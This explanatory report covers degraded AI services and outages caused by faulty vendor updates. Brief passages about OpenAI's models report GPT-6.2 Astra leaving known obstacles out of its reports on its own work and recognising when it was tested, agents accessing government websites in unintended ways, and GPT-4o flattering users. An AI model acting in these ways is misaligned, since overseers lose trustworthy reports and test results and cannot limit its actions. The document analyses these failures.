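Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is not strong proof that OpenAI acted because of its promise. In 2025, the only warning was a feeling among some testers, whereas in 2026 OpenAI had tests that measured the problem, so the decision did not show whether the company would block a launch on testers' judgement alone. OpenAI also had more recent reasons to be careful. It had disclosed that its AI agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in unintended ways, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), although the reports did not establish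 that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved.

OpenAI's next release makes the standard harder to determine. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra with a safety report, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines in detail. OpenAI found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. The decline may have been smaller this time, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how much decline OpenAI will accept.

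GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a launch rule that depends on test results offers less protection.

Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight.

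## How have other AI services got worse without going down?

A vendor can introduce a fault into a hosted AI service in four places: training, the serving infrastructure (the machines and software that run the model), the harness, and the system prompt. The GPT-4o update went wrong in training. Anthropic's Claude models were affected by faults in the serving infrastructure, Claude Code by faults in the harness, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by faults in the system prompt. All three services kept answering.

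### Claude in August and September 2025: the serving infrastructure

Three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. One layer of software decides which server handles a request, and another turns the model's calculations into words.

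The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming feature, a context window of a million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers, which misrouted many more of them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, 20 times the initial share.

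The damage was uneven. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server would probably stay there.

Sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on the server where it began, changes what users report. Suppose 16 per cent of messages go to the wrong server and every conversation has ten messages. If each message were routed separately at random, about 83 conversations in 100 would include at least one misrouted message, and most users would agree that Claude had become a bit unreliable. If routing were sticky, 16 conversations would be misrouted from start to finish and 84 would be normal. Anthropic's routing was closer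 to the sticky case, so some users had persistent trouble while others truthfully said they had none.

The second bug corrupted the text itself. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use Google chips, and they sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. A program can easily scan for stray characters, and Anthropic has since added a test for them.

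The third bug was the hardest to find, because it was in the step that chooses each token. Claude assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software keeps the most likely ones, usually up to a combined probability of 99 or 99.9 per cent, and picks one of them at random. Claude calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. The two formats can rank tokens differently. For example, 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so two tokens that are ranked in one step can be tied in another. As a result, the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the list.

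Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it released a proper fix for the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary now. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together) this method returned completely wrong results. CrowdStrike's missing 21st value had similarly stayed hidden because the rules happened not to use it.

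The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in the model Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September, then rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September after users described matching symptoms. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back too as a precaution. It then switched to the exact method of ranking tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

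### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a canary group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may not detect the problem. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not look at the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change to the routing.

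Some users suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had secretly swapped the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, but its piecemeal disclosures probably added to the suspicion. Willison (2025) noted that the company had already reported one fault, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, before it announced two more on 9 September. The status notice announcing them, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the routing error as ending on 4 September, but Anthropic did not finish installing the fix on its own platforms and Vertex AI until 16 September, or on Bedrock until 18 September, 44 days after the error began.

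Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The programmer Mike Hearn was unimpressed. In a comment in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, he pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automated checks on individual pieces of code. The criticism is fair for the token-selection bug, since a program can check whether a list of the most likely tokens is right. Even so, a unit test would have caught the bug only if it had used one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

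### Claude Code in March and April 2026: the harness and the prompt

Seven months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to the lower default reasoning effort and the instruction to keep answers short, both described earlier, and to a bug that discarded the model's previous reasoning.

Anthropic lowered the effort level deliberately, because at the high setting the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its own tests, Anthropic found that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. It announced the 4 March change in a message inside the product and later added reminders that users could choose a different level, but most kept the default. Customers' code had got worse even though nothing had malfunctioned. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

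The reasoning bug began as an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation record so that the model has access to its reasons for earlier changes. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of the conversation, which reduces the processing needed for the next message. After an hour without activity, the copy is gone and the system has to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a comment by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who explained that, in an extreme case, a user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a large part of their allowance with one message.

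On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer had Claude Code reorganise a payments system all morning and returned from a 70-minute lunch, the planned change would have removed the morning's reasoning and kept the afternoon's. The bug would also have removed the afternoon's reasoning, apart from the latest block. The model kept working with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

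The constant deletions also meant that the stored copy no longer matched the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast. So the same bug led to complaints about forgetfulness and about allowances, which looked unrelated.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused harm only in sessions left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how the model's reasoning was displayed, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

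Anthropic added the word limit to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the harm to the word limit in combination with other changes to the prompt, and removed the limit on 20 April.

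### Why the three faults looked like one vague decline

Put side by side, the dates explain much of the confusion.

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in operation | What a user might have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower effort | Claude Code seems less intelligent |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower effort, reasoning bug | It also becomes forgetful after a long break |
| 7 to 10 April | Reasoning bug | It is forgetful after a break but otherwise fine |
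| 10 to 16 April | None of the three | Normal service |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limit | Terse answers and slightly worse code |

Few users would have experienced all of these faults. The first didn't affect anyone who had manually set the effort to high, and the reasoning bug only affected users who had left a session idle for an hour. The word limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code that week had good reason to blame the new model. A customer who investigated on 13 April would probably have found nothing wrong, and might have stopped investigating three days before the next fault began.

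InfoQ reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early responses, which implied that nothing was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with customers and pointed to its published account.

A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ raised the problem that in an automated process, where one task feeds the next, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". This matters more to organisations than to individual programmers, because a person working with Claude Code can see a bad answer and correct it. An exercise could start with a wrong figure in a finished report and no sign of which step produced it.

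Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect the problems users reported in 2025, and they failed again in 2026 despite the promised improvements. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the earlier remedies concerned how Anthropic runs its models and the later faults were in a product built around them. Its new commitments cover that product, Claude Code. More of its staff will use the public version, and Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It will also roll out any change that might make the model less capable gradually, with a period of observation.

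### Grok in 2025: faults in public view

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly when people mention it. In February 2025, several users read its system prompt, which xAI had left visible, and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee, Fortune (2025) reported.

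The fault in May was much more conspicuous. At about 3.15 a.m. Californian time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how, for a few hours that Wednesday, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. According to Neowin, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that the person, whom it did not name, had got round its review process for prompts. The change still affected people using Grok exactly as an approved update would have.

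xAI then published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised stricter checks on changes. This did not settle everything. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not make clear whether those remarks had the same cause, The Decoder (2025) noted.

In July the fault was in the code around the model. At about 11 p.m. Californian time on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares material for the Grok bot on X, and the update reactivated obsolete instructions. These made Grok draw on posts by X users, including extremist ones. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok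 chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that people could still talk to Grok privately during the suspension.

Publishing the prompt would not have warned anyone about the July fault, because the obsolete instructions came in through other code. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was also incomplete. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the emphasis on the people provoking it, but the company later emphasised the update.

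The public noticed these faults quickly because the answers were outrageous or plainly off the subject, and because thousands of people could read and share them. A similar bot used by a bank for private conversations with customers would not have had that audience. If its fault had been a slight political slant instead of praise for Hitler, the customers might not have noticed it either.

### Working out where the cause lies

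The location of a fault affects who experiences it, which gives a customer some chance of narrowing down the cause.

| Where the cause lies | Examples | Who gets worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Everyone using the new version of the model |
| Serving infrastructure | Claude, August and September 2025 | People whose requests reach the affected servers |
| Harness | Claude Code's lower effort and reasoning bug; Grok, July 2025 | Users of one product, sometimes only in certain sessions |
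| System prompt | Claude Code's word limit; Grok, May 2025 | Users of one product, in any conversation that includes the prompt |

A customer who has kept a set of old questions and answers can resend the questions by different routes to narrow down the cause of a decline. If the answers are worse in the vendor's product but not through its API, the cause is probably the harness or the prompt, as it was with Claude Code in 2026. If the same question sometimes gets a good answer and sometimes a bad one, or if answers are worse through one cloud service than another, the cause may be the serving infrastructure. If the answers are worse by every route and on nearly every attempt, that suggests a change to the model itself. Chance variation can produce any of these patterns, so a handful of questions won't be enough.

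Vendors often use the prompt to mask a fault that lies elsewhere, so their remedy is a poor guide to the cause. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o while it prepared the rollback. The later GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to the rewards it had used in training, according to BestHub's *GPT-5.6 Leaked?*. The company removed those rewards and also added a ban on mentioning goblins to the system prompt. In July 2025, xAI similarly rewrote Grok 4's prompt after the model was found to be searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

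Comparing routes also depends on knowing that both lead to the same model, which a shared name doesn't guarantee. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the previous one in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls them the July and August versions. An employee who got different answers from "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT and Codex that week could have mistaken an ordinary difference between versions for a fault.

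Vendors' first notices may offer little help. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. In its first notice, the company said it was investigating a potential issue and would share more when it knew more. "Degraded" could have meant wrong answers, slow answers or failed requests, and customers didn't know which when deciding whether to keep using the model.

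## Which other vendor updates caused mass outages?

Antivirus companies crashed their customers' computers with faulty updates long before CrowdStrike did. More recently, faulty changes at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have cut off thousands of websites and services at once. In most of the best-documented cases, software that had run without trouble for weeks or years failed when it received data that nobody had tested it with.

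### McAfee, April 2010

At 6 a.m. Californian time on 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a new virus definition file, according to Krebs on Security (2010). A definition file lists the patterns that a scanner uses to recognise malicious software. This one included a pattern for the virus W32/Wecorl.a that was too loose and also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows cannot run without. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the scanner treated the file as a virus and tried to remove it. The computers then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010).

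Many companies used a McAfee management tool to send new definitions to all their machines. The tool spread the bad file quickly but could not undo the damage, because it could not reach computers without a network connection. Technicians had to repair most machines by hand, which took about 30 minutes per machine, according to an estimate in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

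McAfee's tests should have caught the fault, because this version of Windows was common. An analyst quoted by IT Business estimated that it had half the enterprise market. McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. Jason (2010), who attended a question session with a McAfee engineer, reported in *Follow-up* that someone at McAfee had altered the environment to match the systems of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored the standard set-up. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with the company's statement.

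McAfee said the update had affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers. Outsiders guessed that it had hit as many as 300,000 computers. According to Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (2010), some emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries. In AFP's *McAfee* (2010), an analyst visiting Intel's headquarters that day described laptops crashing all around.

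Unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, McAfee's scanner worked as designed, but its data was wrong. The hidden weaknesses were the altered test environment and the lack of a safeguard to stop the scanner from removing essential Windows files. McAfee promised to add such a safeguard.

Customers could have protected themselves by waiting a few hours before installing new definitions, as an analyst recommended in Prince (2010), *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. But waiting leaves computers exposed to the newest viruses, and it works only if somebody else installs the update first.

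### Symantec in 2012 and Malwarebytes in 2018

Symantec, another antivirus company, crashed some of its customers' computers on 11 July 2012 without changing any of its code. It released new signatures (detection rules) for SONAR, the part of its product that watches how programs behave. The signatures made SONAR carry out new operations on files. Computers crashed only if they ran Windows XP or Windows Server 2003 and also had certain other products installed, including some that encrypt disks. On those computers, the new operations conflicted with both the other product and the way Windows stores recently used files.

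Symantec (2012) had tested the signatures for compatibility with other software, but the tests missed this combination. It withdrew the signatures about eight and a half hours after releasing them. It did not report how many computers had crashed.

Malwarebytes, which also makes security software, introduced a new format for the entries in its block list so that it could show customers why it had blocked a website. The company had automatic checks for malformed entries but did not apply one of them to the new format. On 27 January 2018 a malformed entry got through and blocked a large range of internet addresses. Some computers used almost 13 gigabytes of memory and some crashed, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Malwarebytes CEO 'heartbroken' after botched program updates cause RAM spikes* (2018). Security Affairs (2018) reported that Malwarebytes withdrew the update after only 16 minutes.

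### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, describes a fault in Service Control, a program that checks every request to Google's cloud services. It checks whether the customer has permission to make the request and is within its usage quota.

On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but a staged rollout tests only the code that runs during it. The new code ran only when Service Control processed a particular kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet, so nothing went wrong during the rollout.

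At about 10.45 a.m. California time on 12 June, Google added a policy that would make the new code run, but some of the policy's fields were blank by mistake. Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to read a missing value, then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google identified two missing protections. The program could have kept running despite the blank field if it had included error handling. A feature flag would have let Google turn the new check on for its own internal projects first, where it believes it would have caught the fault. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used an emergency switch to turn the check off everywhere within 40, but some services took much longer to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service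 issues* (2025) lists the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

Ventrata, one of the customers that lost service, had faults in its online orders and payments. It told its own customers about a possible Google problem 19 minutes before Google published its first notice. The outage had also taken down the system Google uses to publish these notices.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each website request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model needs a feature file that lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file from a database every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

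At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database, as Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day. The program that builds the feature file queries the database for a table's columns, but the query did not specify which copy of the table to use. The change gave the program access to a second copy, so it listed features more than once.

The software that handles Cloudflare's traffic had room for 200 features, and the model used about 60. When the new file exceeded the limit, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file. (The number of features must have more than tripled, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size.) The software checked the file less strictly than it would have checked a customer's, because Cloudflare had produced it. Measurements by ThousandEyes, an internet monitoring company, fit this explanation. During the outage,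 pages lacked components that the software adds only after loading the bot detector's configuration.

Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, a new feature file came from either a changed or an unchanged part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, and everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

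The same file did not crash an older version of the traffic software, which some customers were still using. That version instead gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. This error is a better model for an AI failure than the crash, because the websites stayed up while an automated judgement about their visitors was wrong.

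### Cloudflare, December 2025 and February 2026

On 5 December, Cloudflare began gradually releasing a change that let its security filter inspect larger requests, to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Engineers did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

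Cloudflare turned the tool off with a "killswitch", which disables a single rule in the filter. It had used the killswitch many times, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the result the rule would have produced, found nothing and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years, according to Cloudflare (2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

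Engineers had rolled out the risky-looking change in stages, but the outage came from one that seemed harmless. The killswitch was itself a safety feature. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on a software reliability blog, defends killswitches but points out that every safety feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail.

Cloudflare responded to the two outages with a company-wide programme to make its changes safer, and the next outage came from that programme. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses and ask Cloudflare to direct traffic to them. When a customer wanted to remove a block, staff did part of the work by hand, which Cloudflare considered risky, so it wrote an automated task to do that part instead.

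Cloudflare's task was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selected them empty. The server ignored the empty setting and returned every block, and the task started deleting them all. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those in the service, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Internet users could no longer reach services at those addresses. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what the task would do when it ran by itself, and its test data was not realistic enough to reveal the fault. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the start and end times in their timeline are an hour closer together.

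### A hidden flaw and new data

| Case | Trigger | Hidden flaw | Missed check | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Virus definition that matched a Windows file | No safeguard for essential files | Test environment set up for one customer | Under 0.5% of business customers |
| Symantec, July 2012 | New detection rules | Conflict with Windows and other products | Compatibility tests without that combination | Not published |
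| Malwarebytes, January 2018 | Malformed block-list entry | New format with one check missing | The missing check itself | Not published; live for 16 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | No error handling in two-week-old code | Staged rollout in which the code never ran | Customers worldwide; 7 h 27 min in total |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized feature file | Crash above 200 features | No strict check on internally produced files | Most core traffic; about 3 hours |
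| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Killswitch on a new type of rule | Years-old bug in handling skipped rules | No earlier use on that type of rule | 28% of web traffic; 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Automatic task with an empty setting | Empty setting treated as "all" | No test of the task running by itself | 25% of customers' own address blocks |

Google, CrowdStrike, and Cloudflare (in both November and December) all released software in stages but sent data or settings everywhere at once. The software passes its staged rollout because the data that would break it does not exist yet. When that data arrives, the company treats it as routine because the software has been running well.

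The data that triggers a bug can also come from a customer. Fastly, which like Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites, began releasing software with a hidden bug on 12 May 2021. On 8 June, one customer made a valid change to its settings that triggered the bug, and 85 per cent of Fastly's network started returning errors, according to Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*.

The other cases fit less well. The antivirus companies' accounts describe faulty data but do not mention whether the companies released their software in stages. Cloudflare's February outage began with new code, which started deleting address blocks ten minutes after its release.

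Releasing the data in stages would not have prevented every outage either. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service that directs users to websites, already sent out customers' settings in stages and checked the health of its servers at each stage. On 29 October 2025, a faulty set of settings passed every check because the servers crashed only later, while cleaning up old data. By then the settings had reached the whole network and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft keeps for rollbacks (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). A complete rollout normally took only five to ten minutes, which left little time for a delayed fault to appear. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live (InfoQ, 2025).

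Changes in traffic and server capacity can trigger a hidden flaw even without new data. On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook and Teams, and users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour. Microsoft traced it to a bug in software that it had begun releasing in July and that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026), the bug took effect when traffic rose while server capacity was reduced. Microsoft's tests had used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

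### How far the choice of cases creates the pattern

Famous outages are a biased sample of faulty updates. Suppose vendors make 1,000 faulty changes in a year, 900 to code and 100 to data. Staged rollouts stop 99 per cent of the code faults early, but nothing stops the data faults, so nine code faults and all 100 data faults reach every customer. A list of that year's mass outages would consist mostly of data faults, even though 90 per cent of the faulty changes were to code.

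In this example, the list still accurately shows how mass outages happen, and releasing data updates in stages would prevent most of them. But the list makes faulty data look more common than it is, because lists of outages leave out the updates that caused none. Malwarebytes had routinely sent out about 20,000 updates of the same kind before the one that failed.

The "hidden flaw" half of the pattern is weaker evidence because it is nearly true by definition. If a test had found the flaw, the vendor would probably have fixed it, and there would have been no outage to study.

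Broader records of outages include more varied causes. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. In July, a cooling failure interrupted several of Google's services in one data-centre zone for almost 15 hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Cooter (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Californian outage* that Microsoft accidentally removed network routes the same month, disrupting its cloud services in the western United States for five hours.

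Some outages start with an update but don't involve bad data. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft updated an internal service in Sweden at a busy time of day. The update cleared the service's stored copies of account information, and its requests for new copies raised traffic to another system to about 20 times the normal level. Customers using OpenAI's models through Azure in that region had intermittent failures for almost six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Google's older figures, in which new code triggered slightly more outages than new configuration, also suggest that the pattern is common but far from universal.

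A run of outages at one company can be similarly misleading. Surfing Complexity imagines 12 plane crashes a year, each equally likely to happen in any month. The chance of exactly one crash in every month is about 1 in 18,600, so a month with several crashes is normal and does not show that flying has become more dangerous. By the same reasoning, two Cloudflare outages in 17 days could be bad luck. The argument is less convincing for the February outage, which was not independent of the first two because Cloudflare wrote the faulty task in response to them.

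## How fast does a bad update spread, and what slows it?

The faulty changes described so far took between a few seconds and about a day to reach most of the systems they could affect.

| Case | How the change spread | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A database copied it to every region | Seconds |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | An internal system sent it to every server | Seconds |
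| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Staged rollout with very short stages | Normally 5 to 10 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Customers' computers received it while online | Up to 78 minutes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI moved ChatGPT to the new model gradually | About a day |

A slow rollout limits the damage from a bad update only if somebody notices the fault before the rollout ends. CrowdStrike's file reached an average of about 109,000 devices a minute, if Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million in total is right. OpenAI released its update far more slowly, but still finished the rollout two days before it recognised the fault.

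### What sets the speed

A vendor can change its own servers fastest, because they are always on and nobody else has to approve the change. Quicksilver, Cloudflare's system for distributing settings, reaches 90 per cent of the company's servers within seconds. It also carries customers' own changes, such as a new security rule, and Cloudflare regarded its speed as a feature.

Google's faulty policy spread quickly because of how the database storing it was designed. Google manages customers' usage quotas globally, so the database copies every policy change to all regions almost instantly. In its report, as reproduced by Ventrata, Google promises to spread such data in steps in future, even where the business wants it to be identical everywhere at once.

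Updates take longer to reach customers' computers, which are not always on. Some vendors push updates out, while others wait for each computer to request them (pull). With pull, the interval between requests limits how fast an update spreads. Under either method, a computer that is off or asleep receives nothing. Computers that were offline escaped CrowdStrike's faulty file, so the time of release affected which customers were hit. If the file had gone out eight hours later, it would probably have missed many office computers in Sydney and hit more in New York.

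Automatic updates also spread faster because the vendor doesn't wait for customers' permission. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that the company had sent the file to all customers "in one session", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). Customers could delay new versions of the sensor's code, but not this file.

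Only the provider controls how quickly a hosted model is updated or rolled back. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update slowly to keep the service stable, and the same concern may explain why the original rollout took a day.

### How large a canary group needs to be

Suppose an update crashes the 1 per cent of a vendor's computers that have an unusual combination of software. If the vendor tries the update on one computer chosen at random, it has a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. With two computers, the chance is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. In general, if a share *q* of systems is vulnerable, a canary group of *n* random systems misses the fault with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

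If each machine has a small probability *q* of crashing after the update, the vendor needs a group of roughly 3 divided by *q* machines for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash.

| Share of systems vulnerable | Group needed for a 95% chance | Group needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A vendor that updates a group of 300 computers first can detect a fault about as well in a fleet of 10 million as in one of 100,000. If the fault crashes 1 per cent of computers, about three in the group would crash, compared with 100,000 if the vendor updated all 10 million at once.

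CrowdStrike would have needed very few computers to detect the fault. About 60 per cent of the endpoints at ECU Health crashed, and at that rate, the chance that none of five randomly chosen computers would have crashed is only about 1 per cent.

### Why a large group can still miss the fault

The calculation assumes that the vendor picks its canary group at random and can see when a system in the group fails, but often neither is true.

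If ten of the supermarket chain's 1,000 tills are an old model on which the new software freezes, a random group of 50 tills has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. The chain can avoid this by deliberately putting two old tills in the group.

Vendors often release an update first to their own staff or to volunteers, whose computers may all be fairly new. Symantec's faulty 2012 signatures crashed only computers that ran certain versions of Windows alongside certain other products. If the first group contains no such computers, *q* is zero and the vendor will miss the fault however large the group is. Choosing the group deliberately helps only if the vendor knows which differences matter. The reasoning bug in Claude Code depended on whether users left a session idle for more than an hour, not on what type of computer they had.

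A fault can be present in every system in a group before anything triggers it. Google's faulty code was in every region for two weeks before a policy triggered it. mohitmishra786's *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* reports that the clean-up that crashed the servers in that outage ran more than six minutes after deployment, when the update had already passed its checks.

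Each stage therefore has to last longer than the fault takes to show. In the earlier example of the missing discounts, the vendor needed two days to recognise the fault. If it had updated 50 tills on Monday, 300 more on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday, every till would have had the fault by the time the vendor understood it. With three-day stages, only 50 would. (Fewer tills would also produce fewer complaints, so the vendor might need longer than two days.)

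A trial may also miss a fault because the affected systems show no sign that the vendor is looking for. If the fault affects a share *q* of systems, and only a share *s* of those show such a sign, the chance of missing it in a trial of *n* systems is (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. In the GPT-4o update, *q* was probably high, because the change affected the whole model, but *s* was close to zero, because OpenAI was watching for unhappy users and the users in its trial seemed to like the flattery. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident, wrongly, that the update was good.

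### CrowdStrike's rings

After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages. A new rule goes first to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, which the company calls rings. After each step, the company allows "bake-in time" to collect data on how the rule affects computers. If it finds a problem, it rolls the rule back.

Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike uses each update internally first, then sends it to customers who have chosen early access, and then makes it generally available. Customers can choose to wait longer.

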